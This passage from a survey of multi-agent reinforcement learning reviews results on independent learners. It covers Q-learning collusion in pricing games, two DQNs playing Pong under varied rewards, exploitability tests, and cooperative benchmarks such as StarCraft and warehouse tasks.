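The same paper includes a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment. Both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per step. Two cooperating agents earn 4 each per step, while a lone defector earns 5 once. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 40 and a single defection about 16. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

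Geng and colleagues analysed an actor-critic method, in which each agent learns values and adjusts a separate policy far more slowly. With weak exploration, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation. With moderate exploration, all of them did, but still more exploration made the agents cooperate less. Q-learning has no such separation, so these results only suggest how Q-learners might behave.

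### Coupled learners in pricing games

Economists have found the prisoner's dilemma cycle in models of firms that use Q-learning to set prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism "spontaneous coupling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. In one of their examples, two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and firms with equal prices split it. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so a firm always earns more by charging 0.5, whatever the other charges.

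Suppose both firms use ε-greedy Q-learning with ε = 0.1 and currently prefer the high price. Through rare experiments with the low price, they gradually learn that it earns more, and one firm cuts its price. The other loses its customers and cuts too. Both quickly learn that the low price now earns only about 0.66, but their estimates for the high price still date from when both charged it. They return to the high price at nearly the same time, so neither learns what the high price earns against a rival charging the low price.

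The firms explore independently, but each firm's payoffs depend on both prices, so their estimates rise and fall together. If two firms start with identical and sufficiently high estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous-time method gives a state in which both prefer the high price about 95% of the time. They earn about 0.95 per round, compared with 0.63 if both preferred the low price.

Banchio and Mantegazza also derive how much exploration breaks the coupling. In their main example, two agents can each put $2 into a shared pool, which multiplies the money by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and splits it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. Starting from identical estimates, the agents can sustain cooperation only if

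$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

At $g$ = 1.8 the limit is about 67%, far above the usual exploration rates of 10% or less. At $g$ = 1.1 it is just under 10%. In simulations that did not assume continuous time, learners with ε = 0.1 likewise defected at low $g$ and mostly cooperated at high $g$.

The cause is that the learner updates its estimates at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if a learner updates all its estimates at the same speed, and its opponents keep trying all their actions, it learns the dominant action whenever it has one. A firm could equalize the speeds by calculating after each round what its other price would have earned, or by dividing each update by the probability of choosing that action, as Leslie and Collins did.

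The sudden switches of ε-greedy agents cannot fully explain the irregular cycles that Wunder and colleagues found, although Kianercy and Galstyan attribute the cycles to them. Kianercy and Galstyan's softmax model assumes equal learning speeds, and by Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem even ε-greedy agents learn to defect under that assumption.

Coupling can still occur in somewhat larger games. In a simulated advertising auction, two Q-learners chose which of three keywords to bid on, so each had eight actions. Bidding on all three was the dominant choice. In 18 of 50 runs, each learner instead stopped bidding on the keyword most valuable to the other. This earned them an expected 0.6 per round, compared with 0.3 if both bid on everything.

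*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a related result for any number of Q-learning firms and any finite list of prices. It gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level persist, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

Economists disagree about whether to call this collusion. Many reserve the word for schemes in which firms punish rivals who cut prices, and the learners in the two-price game cannot do that because they don't remember past prices. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the word should cover any mechanism that reliably keeps prices high. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) is more sceptical about the practical importance of such models. It cites work in which enough ε-greedy exploration removes the effect in price competition, and notes little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

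### Neural networks, replay and long games

These models store their estimates in tables, so an agent's estimate for an action does not change once it stops playing that action. The cycles in the prisoner's dilemma and the pricing game depend on this. In a neural network, training on other actions can change the outdated estimate, so the cycles could weaken, strengthen or disappear.

These learners also have no replay memory. In matching pennies, a memory that covered many switches would hold roughly equal numbers of heads and tails from the opponent. Both actions would then have estimated values near 0, and small estimation errors would decide which one was greedy.

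Most of these games also reward the agents after every action. In a long game, an agent may make hundreds of decisions before it receives a reward, and the other agent's learning can change the value of each one. Matching pennies, however, is hard for greedy learners because each agent must choose without seeing the other's move. If both agents can watch each other and react many times a second, a predictable policy may be much harder to exploit.

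## Independent deep Q-networks in Atari Pong

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. Both players see the whole screen, and the first to 21 points wins. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two independent DQNs to play it together from the raw screen images. The revised journal version, published under the same title (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), differs in ways that affect the numbers.

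### Two networks, one screen

The researchers, at the University of Tartu, adapted DeepMind's published DQN code, which handled only one player, to send two players' actions to the game and return two rewards. Each paddle had its own DQN, with the architecture and settings of the 2015 original, and the two networks interacted only through the game. At each step, a network chose to move up, move down, stand still or "fire", which serves the ball.

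Tampuu and colleagues chose Pong partly because it suited the method. Only a handful of the 61 available Atari games had a two-player mode, and in some of those the players took turns. A single DQN could already play Pong at above human level. The team ruled out *Wizard of Wor* because DQN could not manage its mazes. Choosing a game that a single DQN plays well makes it easier to attribute any failure to the second learner, but success in Pong is weak evidence of how independent DQNs would perform in games that are hard for a single DQN.

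Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, or 12.5 million steps. The networks acted on every fourth frame, so this is about 230 hours of play at the console's normal speed. The exploration rate ε fell from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first million steps and then stayed there, so after the first 8% of training, any change in the opponent's behaviour came from learning. The original DQN settings include a replay memory of a million steps, so each network trained on games against versions of its opponent from the last four epochs.

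After every epoch, the researchers saved both networks and had them play ten test games with ε = 0.01. They counted how many times the ball hit a paddle before a player scored, how many times it hit a wall per paddle hit, and how many steps passed before the next serve.

### From competition to cooperation

A player who missed the ball always received −1. The researchers varied the reward ρ for the player who scored. At ρ = 1 the game is ordinary zero-sum Pong, and at ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their interests are identical. The preprint gives these results for test games after 50 epochs, as means and standard deviations:

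| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
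| −1 (cooperative) | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive players missed every ball at first. By the end they served quickly and returned fast shots, and either could win regardless of who served.

The cooperative players instead moved both paddles to the top edge of the field and sent the ball back and forth in a straight horizontal line. At the edge, a random upward move had no effect, and after a random downward move the paddle returned to the edge on the next step. The standard deviation is almost as large as the mean because the agents reached this pattern only in some rallies. According to the journal version, they reached it in every game.

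These players also stopped serving, although the reward was meant to produce long rallies. With ε = 0.01 and four actions, a random serve comes about once in 400 steps, which is close to the waiting time for most values of ρ at or below 0. *How friendly is your AI?*, a Robohub article by the same researchers, explains that the agents quickly learned that the best way to avoid losing the ball is never to launch it.

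The transition between the two extremes is smooth in most of the table, as the Robohub article describes it, but rallies become 66 times longer between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75. An endless rally is the best outcome for any negative ρ, but a player who expects the rally to end soon does better by ending it with a winning shot. At ρ = −0.5, that shot gives the player a reward of −0.5, while a rally that either player is equally likely to lose gives −0.75 on average. With DQN's usual discount factor of 0.99, continuing the rally becomes better than attacking only if the player expects it to last about 40 more steps. At ρ = −0.75, about 15 steps are enough. This rough calculation ignores later points, but it suggests why moderately skilled players might switch to cooperation somewhere in this range.

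In the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues scaled each scheme's rewards so that their absolute values add up to the same total. They did this because a player at ρ = 0 receives only 0 or −1, which makes the training signal weaker than at ρ = 1, where scoring and conceding both count. The journal text also drops some minus signs. It places the jump in paddle-bounces at "ρ = 0.75", but one of its figure captions and the preprint's table put it at −0.75.

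### Games against new opponents

The journal version adds a test of the competitive network against opponents it did not train against. For comparison, Tampuu and colleagues trained a single-player DQN against the game's built-in opponent. That opponent never learns, so the single-player DQN faced an ordinary MDP.

The network trained against another learner improved more slowly at first, because neither player knew how to play. After 50 epochs, it beat the single-player DQN with an average score of 21–2.

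Both networks then played four versions of a hand-coded player that keeps its paddle level with the ball. The versions differ in how often they can choose a new move, from every frame to every fourth frame. The DQNs can choose only on every fourth frame.

| Opponent | Result for the network trained against a learner |
|---|---|
| Single-player DQN | Won 21–2 |
| Hand-coded, new move every frame | Lost by 1.3 points |
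| Hand-coded, every second frame | Won by 4.3 points |
| Hand-coded, every third frame | Won 21–2 |
| Hand-coded, every fourth frame | Won 21–2 |

All results are averages over ten games. The single-player DQN lost to all four hand-coded players on average. Tampuu and colleagues explain that it had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, which did not work against anyone else. A learning opponent would have corrected that weakness, and its changing play also exposed the other network to more situations. In this experiment, training against a changing opponent produced a better general player than training against a fixed one, even though a changing opponent violates the convergence proof's assumption of a fixed environment.

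### Did the networks converge?

Tampuu and colleagues stopped training after 50 epochs because the Q-values had stabilised. Before training, they set aside 500 randomly selected game situations. After each epoch, they recorded each network's highest Q-value in each situation, and the average of these values levelled off.

A flat average value is weak evidence that the policies had settled. In a zero-sum game between equally good players, the average value should be near 0 whether both are beginners or both are experts, so it could stay flat while their play kept changing. In matching pennies, an extreme case, the greedy actions never stop switching although the game's value is always 0. The 500 situations also date from before the agents could return a ball, so they probably include few long rallies.

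The Q-values also look suspiciously high. In most situations in the competitive game, both networks predicted a future reward of about +0.5. One player's gain is the other's loss, so two equally skilled players should expect about 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, +0.5 is the value of a guaranteed point 69 steps away.

Tampuu and colleagues attribute the overestimated Q-values to a known bias of Q-learning. The target uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which is too high on average even if each estimate is unbiased. Bootstrapping then passes the error from state to state. In a long game with a discount factor of 0.99, a bias of 0.005 per step adds up to about 0.5. The paper suggests Double Q-learning to reduce this bias, and points out that biased Q-values need not lead to a bad policy, since the order of the four actions stays the same if all are overestimated by the same amount.

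Part of the +0.5 may be correct. A Q-value estimates the agent's return if it plays its best action from now on, but the opponent it trains against moves randomly 5% of the time. A small positive prediction could therefore be accurate for both networks. It is unclear how much of the +0.5 this explains. One could test this by playing a saved network without exploration against the other with ε = 0.05 and comparing the rewards with the predictions.

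The researchers did not measure exploitability either, which would have required training a new agent against a frozen copy of each player. They also do not report matches between early and late versions of the same network, which might have revealed cycles. They could have run both tests with the saved networks. Their training curves show the competitive network overtaking the slowest hand-coded player early on, but matches against a fixed opponent can reveal only some kinds of cycling.

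The ten random seeds were used for the test games, so the standard deviations in the table show how much ten games between the same two networks varied. Neither version describes repeating the training with a new seed. The journal version comes closest to a repetition, because its new reward sizes would have required new training for the intermediate schemes. The main pattern was the same, with slower serving as ρ fell towards 0 and very long rallies at ρ = −0.75 and below. The high rate of wall-bounces at ρ = 0.25 in the preprint looks like an accident of one training run, because the journal version describes the rate as equally high for all ρ of 0 and above.

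### A tournament with other algorithms

The Tartu experiments compared independent DQNs with a single-player DQN and hand-coded players, but not with other multi-agent methods. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley made that comparison in Pong, Boxing and other games in *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* (2022). They had published the Pong part in a preprint (2021).

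Two of the six methods, DQN and PPO, were independent learners. PPO trains a policy directly. A third method, DRON, is a DQN with an added component that models the opponent. The other three, MADDPG, MAPPO and RMAPPO, use centralised training, and RMAPPO also has a memory of past observations.

Unlike Tampuu and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen, so the networks didn't have to learn to interpret images. Their DQN also included three later improvements, one of them a version of Double Q-learning. The most important difference is that one network played both paddles, with the player's number as an extra input. When Lee and colleagues left out that number, every method except RMAPPO performed poorly, because the input no longer showed which paddle the network was controlling.

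Each method trained for 12 million steps in games cut off after 200 steps. (The preprint gives 1.2 million steps, but it also gives 60,000 games, which at 200 steps each make 12 million.) Then the methods played each other without further learning. Each pair played three games and swapped sides, since the right-hand player always serves first in Pong. A draw counted as a win for both players. The whole procedure was run with five seeds.

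| Method | Games won in Pong | Games won in Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| DRON | 90% | 84% |
| DQN | 88% | 94% |
| MAPPO | 40% | 64% |
| PPO | 36% | 68% |
| MADDPG | 28% | 54% |
| RMAPPO | 24% | 64% |

The gap between DRON and DQN in Pong may be a single result. All the percentages are even numbers, which would fit 50 results per method (five opponents, two sides and five seeds), with 45 wins for DRON and 44 for DQN. The 150 Pong matches would then have produced 153 wins, and since a draw counts as a win for both sides, only three were draws. The Boxing percentages add up to 214 wins in 150 matches, so 64 matches (43%) were draws. DQN's 94% in Boxing therefore means that it rarely lost, though it may not have beaten its opponent in most matches.

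The tournament is better evidence about DQN than about independent learning, because PPO was also an independent learner and did poorly in Pong. Lee and colleagues used default settings throughout, without tuning, and they note that PPO is very sensitive to these settings. The most informative comparison is between the two winners, because they share the same underlying DQN code. That comparison showed almost no benefit from modelling the opponent in Pong.

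### Why Pong is a mild case

In their preprint, Lee and colleagues argue that DRON is supposed to adapt faster when the opponent's strategy changes, so its tiny lead suggests that such changes hardly affect how an agent should play Pong. They add that the shared network probably helped DQN by training it on both sides of the game, and that DRON's lead would likely have been larger with separate networks.

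The rules of Pong make the explanation plausible. While the ball is flying towards a player, the opponent cannot change its path or keep the player from reaching it. The opponent's policy matters only when the ball reaches the other side, where it determines whether the ball comes back, how fast, and at what angle.

When an opponent learns new shots, the player meets different balls, but a ball with a given position, speed and angle still requires the same paddle movement whoever hit it. Old transitions in the replay memory therefore remain correct examples of how to reach such a ball, unlike the old rounds of the A/B game, which taught the agent to prefer the wrong action.

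The value of returning the ball changes as the opponent learns. Suppose that after returning the ball a player wins the point with probability $p$. Counting only this point and ignoring discounting, the return is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, and missing the ball is worth −1. If the opponent improves and $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of a return falls from 0.8 to 0. The player's Q-values may take a long time to catch up, but returning the ball is clearly better than missing it at both values of $p$. This margin between the best action and its alternatives lets independent learners play well while their estimates are wrong.

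Unlike in matching pennies, each player can also see the other's shot and react to it, so a predictable player need not lose. But when the ball is too fast for a paddle to reach after the shot, a player must guess where it will go, and the opponent gains by being unpredictable.

Aiming depends more on the opponent than catching does, because the best angle is one that the particular opponent cannot reach. Tampuu and colleagues' single-player DQN trained against one opponent, and its policy failed against all the others. There may be a good way to play Pong that hardly depends on the opponent, but a learner can still end up with a specialised policy. The DRON comparison cannot rule this out, since DRON might be poor at modelling Pong opponents.

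### Exploiting trained Pong players

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, tested whether a new opponent could learn to exploit trained agents, which the Tartu study did not do. They trained agents for 50,000 games in each of six two-player video games, including Pong. Then they froze each agent and trained a new DQN, the exploiter, from scratch for 10,000 games to beat it. In a symmetric game like Pong, an exploiter that wins points on average has found a weakness. To save computing time, they used the console's memory as input and cut each game to 300 steps.

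One of the methods, called self-play, used ordinary DQNs. One player learned while the other stayed frozen, and in Pong they swapped roles once the learner was winning by an average of 10 points. The exploiter beat the best self-play agent by 4.84 ± 1.23 points per game. It also beat agents from three more elaborate methods, which train against mixtures of past opponents, by 3.6 to 5.3 points.

Nash-DQN, the method Ding and colleagues propose, did much better, and the exploiter lost to it by 1.72 ± 2.61 points. It learns a value for every pair of actions. In each state, it solves the small zero-sum game that these values define, as in Shapley's method. Nash-DQN requires both players' actions during training, so it is not an independent learner.

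A perfect exploiter could never lose on average in a symmetric game, so the negative result means the exploiter was too weak to find the best response. The measured values are therefore lower bounds on how exploitable the agents are. This casts some doubt on how well Nash-DQN resists exploitation, but not on the finding that the self-play agents had weaknesses. To check the method, Ding and colleagues ran the exploiter against exact equilibrium policies in two small random games, where it came within 0.03 and 0.09 of the best possible result.

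These numbers do not directly measure how exploitable Tampuu and colleagues' players were. Those players learned at the same time rather than in turns, from images and in full-length games, so they could be easier or harder to exploit. The results do show that DQNs can learn to play Pong against each other and still be far from an equilibrium, which neither stable Q-values nor a 21–2 win would reveal.

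Boxing shows more clearly that a policy can beat most opponents and still be exploitable. Some of the self-play agents learned to stay in a corner and avoid all contact. Ding and colleagues point out that this works quite well against average opponents, who may never find the hidden boxer. An exploiter that discovered how to reach the boxer quickly learned to win by a large margin. Such a policy would score well in a tournament like Lee and colleagues' if no other entrant had learned to attack the corner.

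### What later papers take from Pong

Tampuu and colleagues concluded in the preprint that DQNs "can become a practical tool" for training agents separately in complex environments. They were more cautious in the journal version, where the corresponding passage reads "might become a useful tool".

Later papers often cite the study for broader claims about independent learning. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that independent Q-learning has no convergence guarantee, but call it a "surprisingly strong baseline even in mixed and competitive games" and cite the Pong study as one of two sources. The study shows that two independent DQNs can learn a competitive game, but it compares them with no other multi-agent method, so it does not show that they are a strong baseline. Lee and colleagues'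 tournament is better evidence for that claim, at least for networks that share their weights. Rashid and colleagues also describe independent learners, including Tampuu and colleagues' version, as prone to instability. Lee and colleagues list the Pong study among works that together report mixed results for independent learning.

More recent Pong results mostly address other questions. Ding's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a chapter on Nash-DQN that includes experiments in two-player video games. *VS-Bench* (2025) has vision-language models play Pong against the built-in opponent in games to three points. Many of the models never scored, so the benchmark also gives credit for the number of steps they survive. Its standard for optimal play is a reinforcement learning agent that scores all three points. At most one player learns in such a test, and the opponent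 is the same kind of fixed program that Tampuu and colleagues' single-player DQN learned to beat without becoming good at Pong.

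## Results in other games: benchmarks, poker and unfamiliar partners

Pong suits independent learners because both players see the whole screen, neither has a partner to coordinate with, and the way to reach a given ball hardly depends on who hit it. Independent learners have a more mixed record in games without these advantages, and the earliest careful tests used tables rather than deep networks.

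### Five obstacles to cooperation

In a fully cooperative game, no agent gains by letting the others down. Tabular Q-learners often miss the best joint policy anyway. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, name five problems that get in their way:

- Pareto-selection: the game has several best joint policies, and a mixture of them is bad. Each agent may pick an action from a best joint policy, yet the actions don't fit together.
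- Non-stationarity: the other agents change their policies as they learn.
- Stochasticity: the game's own rewards or transitions are random, and an agent cannot tell bad luck from a change in its partner's behaviour.
- Alter-exploration: a partner's exploratory move looks like a change of policy, and an agent that reacts to it may unlearn a good policy of its own. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At ε = 0.1 that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.
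- Shadowed equilibria: the best joint policy is riskier than a worse one. Formally, a joint policy X shadows an equilibrium Y if an agent that deviates alone from Y can end up with less than any lone deviator from X would. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, the best payoff of 11 sits next to penalties of −30, while an agent that deviates from the payoff of 5 never gets less than 0.

Matignon and colleagues compared ordinary independent Q-learning with four variants. Distributed Q-learning raises an estimate when a payoff exceeds it and never lowers it, on the optimistic assumption that a partner's mistake caused any lower payoff. Hysteretic Q-learning does lower its estimates, but with a smaller learning rate than it uses to raise them. WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast" policy hill climbing) stores action probabilities separately from its value estimates and changes them faster when the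 agent is doing worse than its average policy would. Recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) gives more weight to an action's best payoff the more often the action produces it, and works only in stateless games.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agents reached the best joint policy. The penalty game has a safe action and two risky ones, and mismatching the risky actions incurs a penalty of $k$. In the two-step game, one agent first chooses between a safe payoff of 7 and a second step, where both agents must pick the same action to earn a higher reward and a mismatch incurs a penalty of $k$.

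| Game | Ordinary | Distributed | Hysteretic | WoLF-PHC | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, $k$ = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty game, $k$ = −100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Climbing game | 16 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Climbing game, partly random payoffs | – | 7 | 82 | – | 100 |
| Climbing game, all payoffs random | – | – | 0 | – | 58 |
| Two-step game, $k$ = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
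| Two-step game, $k$ = −100 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 8 | – |
| Two-step game, $k$ = −100, safe payoff random | 12 | 0 | 39 | 14 | – |

Ordinary Q-learning needed careful tuning to reach 97%. The agents chose their actions by softmax, with a temperature that started at 5,000 and shrank by a constant factor every round. A factor of 0.997 gave 97%, 0.998 gave 73%, and 0.99 gave 62%. A factor of 0.9 gave 0% because the agents stopped exploring before they had learned much.

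In the two-step game, the agents instead explored at a constant rate of ε = 0.05 each. Even after settling on the same action, two agents therefore choose different actions in about 4.9% of their visits to the second step. At $k$ = −100, the penalties average 4.9 per visit, which is large compared with the safe payoff of 7. The agents that missed the best policy always settled on the safe one.

Optimism solves the shadowing problem but fails when payoffs are random. If the safe payoff is 14 or 0 with equal probability, distributed Q-learning keeps only the 14 and overrates the safe action. Random payoffs also become harder to handle with more agents. In a larger version of the penalty game with random payoffs, ordinary Q-learners found the best joint action in 100% of trials with two agents and 98% with three, but only 6% with four and 10% with five. With fixed payoffs, they succeeded in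 every trial with up to five agents.

No algorithm coped with all five problems at once. Matignon and colleagues add that ordinary Q-learning might have done better with a lower learning rate, but would have taken much longer to train. Their results are also for tabular methods, and deep networks add further difficulties.

### Apples and wolves

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) gave two agents separate deep Q-networks and had them play games in which their interests partly conflict. In Gathering, the agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove that agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves more apples for the shooter.

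After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam often if they had trained with scarce apples and long removals, and less if apples had been plentiful or removals short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus or the radius was larger. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

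Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive and peaceful policies from different training conditions against each other and averaged the rewards to find out what kind of dilemma the agents faced. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. In Wolfpack they also found chicken and stag hunt, in which agents defect out of fear that their partner will.

Leibo and colleagues then varied the agents while keeping the games the same. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, and agents with a replay memory of a million transitions rather than 100,000 defected less in both. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where they hunted together more. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks are better at learning the harder behaviour, whether or not it is cooperative. Aiming a beam at a moving rival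 is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

The independent learners' behaviour became stable, but its form depended on network size and memory as well as on payoffs. Leibo and colleagues wanted to describe what such learners do, and called the non-Markovian environment "a feature, not a bug". Their main metrics, beam use and the number of wolves per capture, do not measure how much an agent could gain by changing its policy.

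### StarCraft and the joint target

Comparing independent learners with centrally trained agents can show how much performance is lost by learning independently. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Rashid and colleagues introduced, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI. Each agent sees only what is within a certain distance, and the whole team receives the same reward for damage, kills and victory.

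Rashid and colleagues compared independent Q-learning with two methods that train the agents' Q-networks together. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the agents' Q-values add up to a value for the team, and training moves that sum towards a joint target:

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)\;\longrightarrow\; r+\gamma\sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i,a'_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions. An independent learner instead moves its own $Q_i$ towards $r + \gamma \max Q_i$, as if it had earned the whole team reward alone. A unit that stands idle while its partner makes a kill gets the same reward as the partner. Rashid and colleagues' QMIX replaces the sum with a small network that also takes the full state of the battle as input during training. With either the sum or the network, each agent still picks its own action from its own observations after training.

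The table gives the percentage of test battles won after training. The last column gives the results for a simple rule that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy.

| Own units against enemy units | Independent | VDN | QMIX | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 (a stationary defence) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 24 against 24 | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5 against 5 | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
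| 5 against 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 against 5 | 45 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 10 against 11 | 34 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 9 against 9 | 21 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 8 against 8 | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 2 against 64 | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| Average over all 14 maps | 31 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

Independent learners never won on the other five maps, but VDN almost never won either. On three of the easier maps, independent learners did worse than the simple rule.

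The comparison with VDN is the most informative. Independent Q-learning and VDN used the same agent networks, exploration schedule and replay memory of 5,000 battles, and VDN has no access to the full state. They differ in VDN's joint target, which raised the average from 31% to 53%. All the agents in a team shared one network, even in the independent runs, so the table contains no evidence about separate networks.

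A smaller experiment in the same paper shows one way separate targets mislead learners. One agent chooses between two games. In the first, both agents always get 7. In the second, they get 8 if both play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. With a partner that plays at random, B is worth (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 in the second game, so an independent learner that trains with such a partner prefers the first game. The independent learners and VDN ended up with 7, while QMIX ended up with 8.

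These scores date from 2020, and StarCraft results from that period now seem weaker evidence of teamwork. According to *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), Ellis and colleagues found in 2023 that policies that used only the time step and ignored their observations could solve many of the original maps. A high win rate on those maps therefore need not mean that the agents learned to react to each other, though a low one is still a failure. Ellis and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark with more meaningful hidden information.

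### Twenty-five cooperative tasks

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine algorithms on a wider range of games. They tuned each algorithm separately for each family of tasks, trained it with five random seeds, and did this both with and without parameter sharing. The table gives average returns at the best point in training for selected tasks. The last column shows IA2C, an independent actor-critic method that learns only from its newest games, without replay memory.

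| Task | Independent Q-learning, shared network | Independent Q-learning, separate networks | QMIX, shared | IA2C, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, 2 agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 grid, 3 agents | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Speaker and listener | −18.4 | −18.6 | −11.6 | −12.6 |
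| StarCraft, 3 against 5 | 21.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 4.4 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, 11 × 11 grid | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 26.3 |

The foraging tasks are versions of the grid game that Albrecht and colleagues used, with a maximum return of 1. On small grids the independent Q-learners did as well as any other method. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that walking to the nearest item and trying to lift it is already a good policy and requires little coordination.

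In the warehouse, a robot has to find a requested shelf, load it, and carry it to a workstation before the team earns anything. Independent Q-learning and QMIX both learned almost nothing there. QMIX uses centralised training, so the lack of it cannot be the main reason independent Q-learning failed. IA2C, which is also independent, delivered many shelves, and an independent version of PPO did better still, with 31.8. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that rewards this rare give the value-based methods too little to learn from.

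The comparison between Q-learning and the actor-critic methods is uneven. Papoudakis and colleagues gave the methods without a replay memory ten times as many steps (40 million rather than 4 million in the warehouse), because those methods cannot reuse old experience. They consider this fair when the simulator is fast, but the scores in the last column come from far more play.

In the speaker-and-listener task, one agent knows which landmark is the target and can send signals, while the other can move but must learn what the signals mean. Independent Q-learners did badly with or without parameter sharing, while QMIX and IA2C did much better.

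In StarCraft's 3-against-5 battle, independent Q-learning had the highest return of all nine algorithms, although Rashid and colleagues found that it won only 45% of such battles, while VDN won 91%. These results may not conflict, because the return includes a reward for damage. The enemy's shields regenerate, so a team might earn extra reward by damaging the same enemies again without beating them. Papoudakis and colleagues warn that a higher return does not always mean more wins.

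Parameter sharing improved the average return in every family of tasks except matrix games, and the gains were largest where rewards were rare. It raised independent Q-learning's return from 0.54 to 0.93 in one foraging task and from 11.8 to 21.2 in the 3-against-5 battle.

The benchmark also includes the climbing game, repeated for 25 rounds. With separate networks, independent Q-learning earned 6 per round in all five runs, one less than the 7 that Claus and Boutilier's learners reached. With a shared network it averaged 7.8, and no other algorithm averaged higher in this setting. The mean and spread are consistent with two runs at 11, one at 7 and two at 5.

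In the penalty game with a penalty of 25 or more, the independent Q-learners settled on the safe action in every run and earned 2 per round. With shared networks, all eight other algorithms did the same. Matignon and colleagues' tabular learners reached 10 in 97% of trials with a penalty of 100, but only with a cooling schedule tuned to that game. Careful exploration seems to matter more here than the choice between independent and centralised training.

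### Space Invaders, signals and pursuit

Lee and colleagues also compared independent and centralised methods in five games besides Pong and Boxing. They made Space Invaders fully cooperative by giving both players the sum of their scores. DQN, with one network for both players, scored 15.7, ahead of QMIX (12.5) and MADDPG (9.8) but well behind MAPPO (22.5). The players can move through each other and have the same goal, so each does well by shooting as many aliens as it can.

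DQN's lead over QMIX is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues used a recurrent version of QMIX. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory of past observations, generally did worse in this game, and a recurrent version of DQN scored 12.2, about the same as QMIX. DQN did about as well when the players received a joint reward as when each received its own. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shared network helped, because it could connect the two players' actions with the same high reward.

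In a task called Simple Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only its partner knows, so they have to exchange signals. Memory did help here. DQN scored −66.0 and the recurrent version −52.8, compared with −46.2 for QMIX and −38.0 for MAPPO. Lee and colleagues describe the recurrent DQN as on a par with the centralised methods, which is generous given the 15-point gap to MAPPO, although the scores varied a lot (standard deviations of 12 to 33). The improvement over plain DQN may understate the benefit of memory, because plain DQN had three refinements that the recurrent version lacked.

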